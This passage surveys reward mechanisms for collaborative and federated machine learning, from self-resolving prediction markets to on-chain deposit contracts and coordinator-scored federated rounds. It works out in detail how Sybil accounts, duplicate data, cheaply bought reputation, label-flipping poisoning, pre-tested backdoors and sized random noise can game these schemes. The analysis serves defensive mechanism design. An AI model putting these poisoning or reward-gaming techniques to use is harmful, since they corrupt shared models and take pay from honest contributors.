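Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapted the prediction market behind Abernethy and Frongillo's rule to questions that nobody will ever settle, such as whether a forgotten newsletter counts as spam. People arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed chance, and the last forecast stands in for the truth. If the forecast before yours was p, yours is q and the last one is r, you earn

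r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A participant who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.167 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.087 if it is 50%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the forecast and everyone earns zero, so this uninformative equilibrium pays less than honest reporting.

One weakness is that you could try to mislead the last forecaster, who has seen your report. Srinivasan and colleagues show that your influence fades as more people with independent evidence report after you, so the contract pays the last k people a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones. By their formula, if each person's private evidence is right 80% of the time, 21 later reports keep the final forecast you expect within one percentage point of what you believe. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, 149 later reports are needed.

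The proof assumes that people are rational and indifferent to risk, share the same starting beliefs, have independent evidence and report once each. Extra accounts break the last two assumptions. A person could report an extreme forecast and repeat it from other accounts, and honest forecasters would mistake each repetition for new evidence. Someone who makes 10 of the 121 reports also has about an 8% chance of making the final one.

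There is little evidence that the method works in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had expected a normal settlement, so it wasn't a test of self-resolution. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step.

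### When extra accounts pay

John Douceur of Microsoft Research set out the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). A computer on a network receives only messages, so it can tell two participants from one only if two can do something that one can't, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. A party with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten participants, or as any number if the tests take place at different times. Asking existing participants to vouch for new ones doesn't help, because false participants can vouch too. Douceur concluded that a large network needs a trusted authority to issue identities, because making every identity prove its resources at the same moment is unrealistic. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists auctions, voting, file sharing and data sharing for machine learning among the settings in which researchers have since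 studied false names.

How much an extra account earns depends on the pay rule. Suppose a contract shares 100 units among people who train a model. One party owns ten computers, and ten other people own one each. Every computer does the same amount of useful work and scores 1 point.

| Pay rule | Party's pay with one account | Party's pay with ten accounts | Pay of each other person if the party uses one account |
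|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 9.1 | 50 | 9.1 |
| Proportional to score | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Proportional to the square of the score | 90.9 | 50 | 0.9 |

Under equal pay, the party doesn't need the other nine computers if the contract accepts idle accounts. Under proportional pay, the number of accounts doesn't matter. The squared rule, which Gauntlet uses, lowers total pay when work is split across accounts and raises it when accounts merge. The ten small contributors would each earn 5 units instead of 0.9 if they merged into one account, so they have a strong reason to hand their work to whoever runs it.

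Under proportional pay, splitting work across accounts leaves a person's total pay unchanged only if the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. Copying breaks this condition when the judge scores each submission separately, because a person with one computer can send the same update from ten accounts and collect ten scores for it. If ten other people each submit one update with the same score, this raises the copier's share of the payment from 9.1% to 50%.

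The Shapley value, a popular way of dividing credit, takes overlap into account but can still reward a contributor for submitting the same data under several names. It pays each contributor the average improvement they bring when they join, taken over every possible joining order. Suppose Ann's data alone improves the filter by 6 points, Ben's alone also by 6, and both together by 8. Whoever joins first brings 6 points and the other brings 2, so each earns 4. If Ann submits the same data under ten names, Ben joins first in 1 of every 11 orders, so he earns (6 + 10 × 2)/11 = 2.4 points and Ann's accounts share 5.6. The duplicates move 1.6 points from Ben to Ann without improving the filter.

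Sim and colleagues have the best result on duplicates, but it covers a different case, copies inside a single dataset. If the judge measures data by its size or by how certain it makes the model, copying raises the pay. Sim and colleagues instead score the model's probabilities on a hidden test set. Copies tend to lower this score because they make the model too confident. With this score, Shapley-type payment makes honesty an equilibrium for Bayesian models, which keep track of their own uncertainty. The proof doesn't cover Ann's trick, because it assumes that each provider submits only one dataset and can't pose as several providers. They also warn against using plain accuracy as the score, because it can miss a backdoor.

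### The deposit in an edge-scale design

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) presents a theorem that creating false identities is never profitable. Its design, which has not been implemented, has 10,000 phones train a shared model in two-hour rounds. Cryptography hides the phones' individual updates and reveals only their sum. Each account earns a base payment of $0.01 per round, an adjustment for quality and reputation, and a bonus that depends on how far the combined update moves the model in a new direction. To join, an account needs a stake of $10 and an attestation, a proof that its software is running on approved hardware.

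Splitting an update among several accounts leaves the sum unchanged, so Onobhayedo and Oamen argue that the bonus stays the same and only the base payments multiply. According to their theorem, n accounts beat one only if

(n − 1) × base payment > n × (stake + attestation cost)

For ten accounts, the left side is $0.09 and the right side is more than $100. This comparison makes splitting look unprofitable, but it treats the whole stake as money spent. The paper's separate theorem about replay, in which someone resubmits an old update, counts only the interest lost while the stake is locked up.

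The right figure depends on whether contributors get the stake back, which the design doesn't specify. Onobhayedo and Oamen call it a deposit, and the penalties they list are for faults by the committee that combines the updates. The table shows what nine extra accounts, which together earn $0.09 per round, would cost under each reading, before attestation.

| What happens to each $10 stake | Cost of nine extra stakes | Result of splitting |
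|---|---|---|
| Lost every round | $90 per round | Loses $89.91 per round |
| Paid once and never returned | $90 once | Profitable after 1,000 rounds, or 83 days |
| Returned on leaving, with 5% annual interest forgone | $0.001 per round | Earns about $0.089 per round, or $390 a year |

The theorem holds only if the stake is lost every round, in which case honest contributors would also pay $10 each round to earn a few cents. If the stake is returned, as "deposit" suggests, splitting into several accounts is profitable from the first round unless attestation costs about a cent per account per round. Attestation might well cost that much if every account needs its own phone, but then the hardware requirement keeps out false identities and the stake adds almost no protection.

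The replay theorem also contains two errors. It puts the interest on $10 at about $0.01 per two-hour round, or 438% a year, and it includes a $0.02 training cost, although someone who resubmits an old update doesn't have to train. With both errors corrected, the $0.01 base payment is all profit except for a hundredth of a cent in interest. Replay can eventually earn the bonus too. By default the system remembers 20 directions and drops the oldest, so if every round adds one, an old update counts as new again after about 40 hours.

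Splitting an update between accounts can also raise the bonus. In an appendix, Onobhayedo and Oamen base each account's share on the length of its piece of the update, treated as an arrow. An arrow of length 5 can be split into two arrows of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles, so two accounts would be paid for a total length of 7. Onobhayedo and Oamen mention that the pieces' lengths can add up to more than the length of the full update, but leave this out of the final comparison. It is unclear who would measure the lengths, since the cryptography hides the individual updates.

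A refundable $10 stake outweighs a gain of $0.01 per round only if the chance of losing it is at least 1 in 1,000 per round. That is a modest requirement if somebody can spot false accounts, but it's harder to meet when nobody can see what any one account sent.

### Admitting only known parties

The other option that Douceur left open is a trusted issuer of identities. *SkyChain Intelligence* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a network of drones that carry out computing tasks for one another but don't train a shared model. Only authenticated drones can join the blockchain. After each task, the drone that requested it reports success or failure, and a contract updates the reputation of the drone that did it. Luo and colleagues argue that building up many false identities would take too much time and money because new members start with a low or neutral reputation.

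They didn't test that argument. Their simulations tested unreliable members rather than false ones. When 10% of the drones accepted tasks and then dropped 90% of them, the network still completed 94.1% of all tasks in the basic scenario. Their formula also seems to make reputations easy to build if members cooperate. With their settings, a drone that starts from zero reaches 0.87 out of 1 after 30 reports of success, and two colluding members could send each other those reports for tasks that never took place.

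Authentication makes extra accounts difficult to get, but somebody has to decide who may join, and everyone else has to trust that decision. The body in charge can admit its friends, turn away a competitor or let one company register ten subsidiaries. Authentication also ends open entry. That may matter little to a few hospitals pooling patient data, because they already know one another and can sign contracts. Verified membership would also satisfy the identity assumption in Chen and colleagues' proofs, though the hospitals could still agree among themselves on what to report. The operator of a public spam filter that needs labels from thousands of people would have to check all their identities, and many of those people would probably not apply for a few cents.

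## Simulations: contracts that let the model judge the data

Harris and Waggoner's 2019 paper also describes "Deposit, Refund, and Take: Self-Assessment", a contract for cases where nobody can supply a test set. It needs no panel of labellers either, because it uses the shared model to judge whether a contribution was good. According to Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, the contract "requires no oversight".

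### Deposit, refund and take

Someone first publishes a partly trained model in a contract. After that, the contract works as follows:

1. **Deposit.** A contributor sends an example and a label and locks up a deposit, d. The contract stores the example and trains the model on it.
2. **Refund.** After a waiting time, the contributor can ask for the deposit back. The contract runs the current model on the example and returns the whole deposit if the model's answer matches the label. It also adds 1 to n, the contributor's count of refunded examples.
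3. **Take.** If the answer doesn't match, other accounts can report the example and take part of the deposit. A reporter needs at least one refunded example, and nobody can report their own.

The size of the deposit depends on how recently someone last updated the model:

d ∝ 1 / (time since the last update)

If the contract requires 30 units after ten minutes without new data, it requires 5 after an hour and 300 after one minute. This makes bursts of bad data expensive and keeps the model from changing too abruptly for its users.

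A reporter's share depends on their record:

reward = d × n(reporter) / (total n of all contributors)

Suppose contributors to the spam filter have ten refunded examples in total, and six are Ann's. Somebody submits a prize message labelled "not spam" with a deposit of 30 units, and the filter still classifies it as spam when the waiting period ends. Ann can take 30 × 6/10 = 18 units, and the others can take the remaining 12. If they don't claim their share, the contract's creator can collect it after a longer wait, and eventually anyone can.

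The waiting time gives people a chance to correct a wrong label by sending the same message with the right one. Harris and Waggoner compare this to fixing a bad edit on Wikipedia and suggest waiting at least a week. The refund depends on how the model has changed in the meantime. For example, a message might contain four words that the filter knows and have a score of 6, where any score above zero means spam. An honest contributor labels it "not spam". A perceptron that changes each weight by 1 lowers the score to 2, so the filter still classifies the message as spam, and the contributor stands to lose the deposit. Sending the message again lowers the score to −2, and both deposits come back. A spammer can also recover deposits this way by repeating a wrong label. Harris and Waggoner warn that a very sensitive model might lead to refunds for bad data before anyone corrects it, while a less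 sensitive one needs a longer wait.

### Why the model has to start out accurate

If the filter classifies 85% of new messages correctly, and we ignore what it learns from them, the contract refunds about 85% of correct labels and 15% of reversed ones. At 60% accuracy it refunds about 60% and 40%, and below 50% liars do better than honest contributors. Harris and Waggoner therefore require a model that already classifies fairly well. Someone has to supply correct labels to train it, and the other contributors have to trust those labels.

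Even a good model penalises some useful data, because the filter learns most from the messages it misclassifies, and the senders of those messages are the most likely to lose their deposits. Harris and Waggoner also advise against sending ambiguous examples, such as the review "The movie is okay" when the only labels are "happy" and "sad".

The contract has no outside source of money. In the project's FAQ, Microsoft says that if nobody sends bad data, contributors get their deposits back without a profit. Contributors still pay transaction fees, so an honest one loses a little money unless somebody else sends data that the model rejects. Microsoft expects people to contribute because they use the model themselves.

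### Two agents and three tasks

In their 2019 simulation, Harris and Waggoner trained a perceptron on 2,000 of 25,000 film reviews, and two simulated participants sent in the other 23,000. One was honest and made a profit. The other sent bad data, spent about twice as much on deposits and submitted one sixth as often. According to *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain Simulation*, the notes published with the code, the model's accuracy stayed at around 79%.

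*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) extended the test to three tasks: spotting fake news, telling cycling from running in fitness-tracker data, and sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Besides the perceptron, Harris tried a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature appears under each label, and a nearest centroid classifier, which averages the examples for each label and picks the label with the closer average. Each model started with 10% of the training data, and two agents sent in the rest.

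| | Honest agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest deposit it will pay, on average | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between submissions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting when its turn comes | Model's accuracy plus 15 percentage points | 100% |

At these rates, about one submission in seven is hostile. The agents could claim refunds and report each other's examples after one day, and either agent could take what was left of a deposit after nine days.

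The honest agent made a profit and the hostile agent lost money with every model on every task. On the film reviews, the hostile agent lost most or all of its 10,000 units. Because deposits only move between the two agents, the honest agent could at most double its money. The balances rose and fell in nine-day cycles. Neither agent's record entitled it to all of a rejected deposit, so the rest stayed locked until the ninth day.

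The models mostly kept their accuracy. On the fake news data, the perceptron did best, and naive Bayes exceeded the accuracy it reaches when trained on all the data. On the fitness data, naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed close to their all-data accuracies of 97.0% and 95.1%, but the perceptron's accuracy dropped sharply several times before recovering. Harris suggests this is because a perceptron changes only when it makes a mistake, so correct examples that it already classifies correctly don't reinforce it. All three models kept their accuracy on the film reviews, where naive Bayes did best.

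A temporary collapse can still cost honest contributors money, because while the model is wrong, the hostile agent can report correct examples and take some of their deposits. Harris found that it couldn't take most of the money, because it had far fewer refunded examples than the honest agent.

### What the simulations leave out

The hostile agent reverses every label. It never sends a correct example to build up a record, never opens a second account, and starts with the same balance as the honest agent. Harris leaves to future work how much honest contributors would have to spend to stop a much richer attacker.

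Before submitting, the honest agent checks the model's accuracy on a test set, which is information the contract doesn't provide. At 85% or above it always submits, and at 60% it submits three times out of four. Contributors to a real spam filter could do this only if somebody kept a set of correctly labelled messages and tested the filter on them. Harris recommends that users keep their own hidden test sets or rely on an organisation that publishes ratings. The test set wouldn't decide who gets paid, but honest contributors would need it to know when their deposits were at risk. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim that the mechanism needs no oversight.

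### Buying a record with easy examples

Harris and Waggoner point out that contributors may be tempted to send only examples whose labels the model already predicts. They treat this mainly as a source of bias in the model, and note that each submission still costs a transaction fee and that the contract could reject duplicates. But refunded examples also determine who gets the deposits from rejected ones, so easy examples can earn a contributor more than the refund.

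As before, Ann has six of the ten refunded examples. An attacker sends 90 obvious spam messages, all correctly labelled and worded slightly differently, and gets 90 refunds. On an otherwise quiet contract, sending one message an hour would require a deposit of 5 units each. With a one-day wait for refunds, the attacker would have about 120 units locked up at a time and would finish submitting in under four days. Submitting an easy message and claiming the refund takes very roughly 316,000 gas, or 37 cents at April 2026 prices, so all 90 would cost about $33.

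There are now 100 refunded examples. When the contract next rejects a 30-unit deposit, Ann can take 1.80 units instead of 18, and the attacker can take 27. If a unit is worth a dollar, two such deposits more than cover the fees.

Rejected deposits can come from honest people. With the filter at 85% accuracy, about 15% of honest labels will fail the check, again ignoring what the model learns from them. At 30 units per deposit, the attacker can expect to collect 0.15 × 27 = 4.05 units for each honest message from someone else. Without the attacker, honest contributors would have shared that money among themselves.

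A record of past refunds also makes poisoning cheaper. Harris and Waggoner designed the reward formula partly to stop people from using a second account to recover the whole deposit on their own bad data. The second account gets only its share of the deposit, and it has to earn refunds first. But if the attacker's second account has 90 of the 100 refunds, it recovers 27 of every 30 units that the first account loses, so a wrong label costs the attacker 3 units instead of 30. The attack is easiest at the beginning, because the first account to get a refund has all the refunds until another account gets one.

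Easy examples can also keep the deposit high. Suppose an attacker sends one every five minutes and every submission restarts the clock that sets the deposit. On the scale used above, the deposit never drops below 60 units, which is more than Harris's honest agent is usually willing to pay. With a one-day wait, the attacker would have 17,280 refundable units locked up at a time and would pay about $107 a day in fees. Easy examples also make a nearest centroid model harder to correct. A new example moves its label's average by about a thousandth of the distance between them after 1,000 examples, but by only a ten-thousandth after 10,000.

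Rejecting duplicates would make the attack harder, although the contract would have to recognise reworded messages. The contract could instead count only the refunded examples that the model got wrong when they were submitted. That would remove the reward for easy data, but a person with two accounts could use one to corrupt a classification and the other to correct it. Nobody appears to have simulated either change.

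### What it costs to keep the model on-chain

Microsoft keeps the model in the contract because a copy on a file-sharing network could disappear if the computer hosting it goes offline. Harris gives these gas costs for the perceptron, with dollar amounts at September 2020 prices of 4 gwei per unit of gas and $373 per ether:

| Task | Publishing the model | Adding an example that changes it | Claiming a refund | Reporting an example |
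|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 30,967,145 gas ($46.20) | 263,517 ($0.39) | 138,028 ($0.21) | 102,484 ($0.15) |
| Fitness data | 8,977,816 ($13.39) | 227,047 ($0.34) | 133,745 ($0.20) | 98,238 ($0.15) |
| Film reviews | 30,875,193 ($46.07) | 332,927 ($0.50) | 145,601 ($0.22) | 110,157 ($0.16) |

The same amounts of gas would cost about a fifth less at April 2026 prices. Publishing a model for the two text tasks is expensive because the contract has to store 1,000 weights, while the fitness data has nine inputs. Naive Bayes and nearest centroid store separate numbers for each label, and on the text tasks they needed 55 million to 67 million gas. These models didn't fit into one block, so the owner would have had to upload them in several transactions. For refunds and reports, running the model inside the contract costs the most. An honest contributor who sends one example that changes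 the model and then collects the refund pays 54 to 72 cents in 2020 money.

Neural networks cost more. In *Generation of Optimized Solidity Code for Machine Learning Models using LLMs* (2025), uploading the weights of a small network that reads handwritten digits cost 0.2949 ether, or $737 at the time. The network classified 86.0% of 1,000 test images correctly on an ordinary computer but only 81.1% in the contract, probably because of rounding to whole numbers. A model whose answers change in the contract would also reject some labels that the original model accepts.

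Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, avoided the rounding problem by multiplying their models' weights by at least a trillion before rounding them. The models flag transactions likely to be attacks on financial contracts, and none of those tested lost precision at that scale.

To save gas, they train on a layer-2 chain, a cheaper blockchain that processes transactions in batches and records them on Ethereum. They then copy the finished weights to Ethereum, where a contract checks them against a hash sent in advance. Copying a linear model takes 231,168 gas, or about 27 cents at April 2026 prices, and copying one of their larger neural networks takes 19.4 million gas, or $23. Although that network has only seven inputs, running it once in an Ethereum contract takes 969,788 gas ($1.14).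 A deposit, refund and take contract would have to run it for every refund and every report.

### Later systems

Ben Chaabene, Amayed and Cheriet (2022), in *Leveraging Centric Data Federated Learning Using Blockchain For Integrity Assurance*, reused deposits and refunds but stored large datasets on IPFS, a file-sharing network, with only their hashes in the contract. The model's owner funds a reward for people who find and correct bad data. In a test with two contributors, the malicious one's balance fell almost to zero, and accuracy on film reviews rose from 78% to 82.9%. The extra training data alone could explain the improvement. Ben Chaabene and colleagues ran the system on a local network and acknowledge that the contract treats a whole dataset file as a single contribution, with one deposit and one reward. A poisoner could therefore submit thousands of wrong labels with a single deposit.

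Several other projects drew on Harris and Waggoner's paper without letting the model decide who gets paid. DIN's *The Reward Mechnism*, the documentation of a data-collection network, adopts their bounty contract almost word for word and lists the reward for validators as "coming soon". Kashef and Yeh (2020) built a film recommender in *Trust-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems on the Blockchain*. Pranto, Hasib and colleagues (2022) note in *Blockchain and Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* that it lacked a performance analysis. They designed a fraud detector for online shops, in which each company trains the model on its own private data and the blockchain records only the resulting scores. Companies earn more for improvements that are more difficult.

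*Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (2024) describes the system closest to the spam filter. The system requires a deposit with each batch of data, retrains the model off-chain, and compares the model's accuracy on a base dataset before and after retraining. Contributors lose their deposit if accuracy falls, even if they meant well. They earn nothing for data the model has already learned from, which avoids the problem of easy examples, but somebody has to choose the base dataset and run the comparison.

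Alhaidari and colleagues put the test set on the layer-2 chain, where everyone can see it. Their contract accepts an update only if it improves at least one of four performance measures without lowering any other, and contributors who fail the test lose their stake. They trained models on 50 genuine examples and then added hostile ones, equal to half the training data, with reversed labels or added noise. The filtered models stayed stable, while unfiltered linear models got much worse. However, they seem to have measured performance on the same test set that decided which updates to accept. If so, the filtered scores could not have fallen, whatever the attackers sent.

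A public test set also lets a poisoner check whether an update with a hidden backdoor will pass before submitting it. Alhaidari and colleagues let people with a stake vote to change the test set or undo an update, which could remove a backdoor once somebody notices it. They acknowledge that a wealthy attacker could buy enough votes to control both decisions, and they leave detecting backdoors to future work.

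## Simulations: reward contracts for federated learning

A contract that uses its model to judge data needs access to each example. In federated learning it has no such access, because participants keep their data and send only changes to the model. The contract also can't do much computation to judge those changes, which, according to *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), rules out scoring methods that retrain a model or run large evaluations. The paper's own rule scores a participant from a single comparison of reports. This takes little enough computation to run in a contract, but it makes the score depend on other participants' reports.

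Most designs hand the judging to a coordinator off-chain instead. A typical round has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to some of the participants, usually called clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update.
3. The coordinator averages the updates into a new model and gives each update a score.
4. A contract divides the round's reward according to the scores.

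In the version in *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026), the coordinator also decides who loses a stake. It publishes a report on a file-sharing network and sends the contract a hash that summarises its decisions. The hash stops the coordinator from altering those decisions later, but it doesn't show that they were right.

### Earlier designs without a central scorer

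*DeepChain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2018) aims to remove the server because a dishonest one could spy on participants or miscalculate the average. In the same group's patent application, *Auditable Privacy Protection Deep Learning Platform Construction Method* (2020), participants pay a deposit and upload their updates in encrypted form. Authorised "miners" add up the encrypted updates without being able to read them, and earn a reward once others have verified the sum. Decrypting the sum requires a piece of the key from every participant.

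DeepChain participants lose their deposits if they break the protocol, for example by encrypting an update incorrectly. Nobody checks whether the update is useful, so a participant who correctly encrypts random numbers keeps the deposit. DeepChain therefore relies on participants to train honestly. According to *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023), it also assumes an honest majority among those who run the chain and process the updates.

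Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *iDML*, used validators' votes to judge quality. Their system is for devices that train one another's models when they meet. A "learner" pays tokens into the contract, a "neighbour" trains the learner's model on its own data, and both send the contract a hash of the result. Validators then test the model from before and after this training, and vote yes if its accuracy rose or fell by no more than a set tolerance. Neighbours and validators must have staked tokens.

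Suppose the learner pays 10 tokens, 70% of which is meant for the neighbour, and three validators vote. The rules of Yu and colleagues give these results:

| Votes | Neighbour | Each yes voter | Each no voter | Learner's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | +7 | +1 | – | Spent |
| 2 yes, 1 no | +7 | +2 | −1 | Spent |
| 1 yes, 2 no | −10 | −3.33 | +6.67 | Returned |
| 3 no | −10 | – | +3.33 | Returned |

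(The published formula for the last row divides by the number of yes votes, which is zero. The table assumes that it should divide by the number of no votes.)

Validators earn more for rejecting work than for approving it. If all three always vote no without testing anything, each earns 3.33 tokens instead of 1, and a validator who votes yes while the others vote no loses 3.33. A learner who controls two of the three validators does even better, since they get their payment back, collect 13.33 tokens from the neighbour and the honest validator, and keep the trained model.

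Yu and colleagues tested other attacks by simulating 50 devices, ten of which reversed labels in their data. At first, accuracy fell about as much as it did without the contract. After about 40,000 blocks, the attackers had lost too much of their stakes to keep taking part, and accuracy began to rise again. The test did not include validators who vote down good work. One encounter used 457,225 gas, which cost about $10 in January 2023 and would cost about 54 cents at April 2026 prices.

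### Two contracts and thirty clients

Sendros and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a coordinator-scored contract, connecting working contracts to a simulated training run. They wrote two versions, both of which pay in a token that holders can spend on the project's services but cannot sell.

The first contract publishes each client's score and pays in proportion to the score times the client's stake, which here represents computing resources. The second keeps the scores private. Each client uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its score is at least 50 out of 100 without revealing anything else about the score. The contract then divides the whole reward among the clients who passed, in proportion to stake.

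The score is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the average of all the updates. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The coordinator multiplies the similarity by 100, rounds down and replaces negative scores with zero.

Thirty clients, each with a different mix of MNIST digits, trained a network of about 44,000 parameters for 20 rounds, with ten clients chosen for each round. Of the five hostile clients, two sent zeros, two sent random noise, and one resent updates from five rounds earlier. Sendros and colleagues ran the simulation three times with different random seeds.

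| | Public scores | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile clients' share of rewards, on average | 10.27% | 24.51% |
| Lowest and highest share in the three runs | 9.30% and 10.90% | 15.09% and 31.58% |
| Inequality among honest clients (0 is equal pay) | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Rounds out of 20 that paid nobody | 0 | 1.33 |
| Rounds out of 20 that paid only hostile clients | 0 | 3 |

With public scores, the contract gave the two hostile clients that sent zeros a score of zero and no reward, but it paid the other three almost as much as honest clients. Those three made up 10% of all clients and collected 10.27% of the rewards, an average of 3.4% each, compared with 3.6% for each honest client. Sendros and colleagues count the 10.27% as a success for public scores because hostile clients made up 16.67% of all clients, but the 16.67% includes the two that earned nothing.

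The hidden-score contract did worse, and its failure came late. In the run that Sendros and colleagues report in detail, the threshold worked at first and then turned against honest clients:

| Rounds | Clients who passed, out of 10 | Hostile clients among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 7–9 | 0 |
| 6–9 | 5–8 | 0 |
| 10–13 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–16 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| 17–20 | 1–2 | All |

In round 14 nobody passed, and the payment transaction failed. In the last four rounds a client sending random noise took the entire reward.

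### Why noise scores well late in training

The coordinator compares each update with an average that already contains it. With K clients in a round, each update makes up 1/K of the average. Random noise in 44,000 dimensions is almost exactly at right angles to every other update, so the only part of the average that it resembles is its own share. The cosine is then

score ≈ (length of the update) / (K × length of the average)

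The noise had a typical size of 0.01 per parameter, which gives a length of 0.01 × √44,000 ≈ 2.1, and that length stayed the same throughout. The average got shorter, because honest clients had less left to correct as the model improved. In round 2 its length was 1.73, so the formula gives 2.1 / (10 × 1.73) = 0.12. Once the length fell to 0.42, the formula gives

2.1 / (10 × 0.42) = 0.5

which is exactly the threshold. By round 20 the length was 0.33, and the noise scored 0.64. The formula matched the measured score to within 4% in all 11 rounds in which a noise client took part. Sendros and colleagues say that noise crossed the threshold in round 10, but its measured score there was 0.496, which rounds down to 49. It first passed in round 12.

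Meanwhile the average score of honest clients fell from 72 in rounds 1–5 to 28 in rounds 16–20, partly because of the noise itself. In round 20 the average of all updates had a length of 0.33, and the noise client's update, weighted by one tenth, had a length of 0.21. Honest updates are at right angles to the noise, which lowered their scores by roughly a quarter.

The public contract has the same problem, although it is hard to see in the 20-round average. If a noise client scores 64 and nine honest clients average 28, the noise client receives 64 / (9 × 28 + 64) = 20% of the round's payment, twice what it would get from an equal split.

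An attacker who knows the formula doesn't have to wait for round 12. The experiment used noise of a fixed size, but a real attacker can choose the size. In round 2, noise five times as large would have scored about 0.52, even after accounting for how it would have lengthened the average. It would also have damaged the model, unless the coordinator limited the size of updates. Two accounts can attack less conspicuously by sending identical noise, because each is then scored against an average that contains the other's copy. By the same calculation, each would have scored about 0.55 in round 5, when a single noise client scored 0.30.

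### What flat pay gives to false identities

Sendros and colleagues also worked out what false identities earn when their scores are fixed. Suppose n honest clients have an average score of h, an attacker runs m accounts that each score s, and every account has the same stake. With public scores, the attacker's share is

m × s / (n × h + m × s)

With hidden scores, everyone who passes earns the same, so the share is

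m / (n + m)

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by s gives m / (n × h/s + m), which differs from the second formula only by the factor h/s. Hiding the scores therefore helps the attacker whenever honest clients do better work than the attacker's accounts, provided all of them pass the threshold.

In the example from Sendros and colleagues, 20 honest clients score 75 each and an attacker's ten false clients score 50 each. With public scores, the attacker gets 500 / (1,500 + 500) = 25.0% of the reward, although the paper prints 25.4%. With hidden scores, the attacker gets 10/30 = 33.3%. A single false client would get 3.2% with public scores and 4.8% with hidden scores.

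The hidden-score contract overpays weak work, regardless of who does it or how many accounts they use. The paper describes this as a trade-off between privacy and resistance to Sybil attacks, but one account with ten stakes would collect the same shares as ten accounts with one stake each.

The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment's worst rounds. It assumes that everyone passes, but honest clients failed in rounds 17 to 20. A public threshold with equal pay above it would have failed in the same way. Privacy is still a reason to choose flat pay. Payments on a public blockchain are visible, so a contract that paid in proportion to a hidden score would reveal the score. Paying for quality while keeping scores secret would require hiding the payments too.

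### An honest coordinator and a proof about nothing in particular

Both contracts trust the coordinator completely. Only the coordinator sees the updates, so nobody else can recalculate the scores, and it could register its own accounts and give them scores of 100 every round. It also knows all the hidden scores, so they are hidden only from the public.

The proof has a more basic gap, which Sendros and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the client knows some number of at least 50, but nothing ties that number to the score the coordinator calculated. A client that sent zeros could make up a score of 90 and prove that it passes. The simulated clients proved only their real scores, so informed cheats could probably take more than 24.51%. To close the gap, the coordinator would sign each score together with the round number and the client's address, and the proof would cover the signature.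 Without the round number, a client might also be able to reuse an old proof in a later round.

The experiment also used a stand-in for the program that checks the proofs, which accepted them without doing the cryptography. In a real contract, that check would use about 175,000 gas per proof. With that added, the 20-round run would use 29.8 million gas (about $35 at April 2026 prices), compared with 13.0 million (about $15) for public scores.

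The bias follows from the mathematics and would appear in any model scored this way, but the round in which noise overtakes honest work would differ between models. Three runs of a 44,000-parameter network are little evidence of when it would happen in a larger one.

### Repairing the score

The most direct fix is to compare each update with the average of the *other* updates. A lone client sending noise would then score close to zero, but two accounts sending the same noise would still raise each other's scores. Honest clients would also lose the part of their score that comes from their own update. Their scores already averaged only 28 late in training, so a fixed threshold of 50 would still exclude most of them. Sendros and colleagues add that the proof would become more complex.

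They also suggest stopping training before the average gets too short, and changing the threshold as training progresses. The changing threshold would need a proof about earlier rounds. Another option is to score clients on their past record as well as the current round. That would keep scores low for the noise clients in their experiment, which scored badly for the first ten rounds, but not for an attacker who does honest work early and sends noise later.

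Shapley values avoid the problem by rewarding the average improvement an update brings, not its direction. The coordinator scores a round by building and testing a model from every possible combination of updates. Noise that doesn't improve the model earns no reward, however large the update is.

The number of tests doubles with every additional client. Ten clients have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 20 rounds need about 20,000 tests. Thirty clients have more than a billion combinations in a single round. Sendros and colleagues also mention that Shapley scores for federated learning tend to be volatile. Approximations need fewer tests, but every version needs a trusted test set, and a client could still take credit from others with duplicate updates, just as duplicates let Ann take some of Ben's credit earlier.

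### Putting the coordinator in a sealed chip

In *FLAI Protocol*, Yune and Balan (2026) try to use special hardware to remove the trusted coordinator. Their scoring program runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and the contract checks the signature before paying. Yune is chief executive of Balkeum Labs, the company behind the protocol.

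Each client's update goes to about five others, who rate its quality. The enclave multiplies that rating by four more factors: how many of the possible labels the client has data for, how promptly the client replied, how much data it has, and its reputation. In simulations with up to 500 clients, free-riders collected less than 1% of the rewards. When Yune and Balan removed the reputation factor, free-riders collected 8–10%. Ten colluding clients gained at most 7%.

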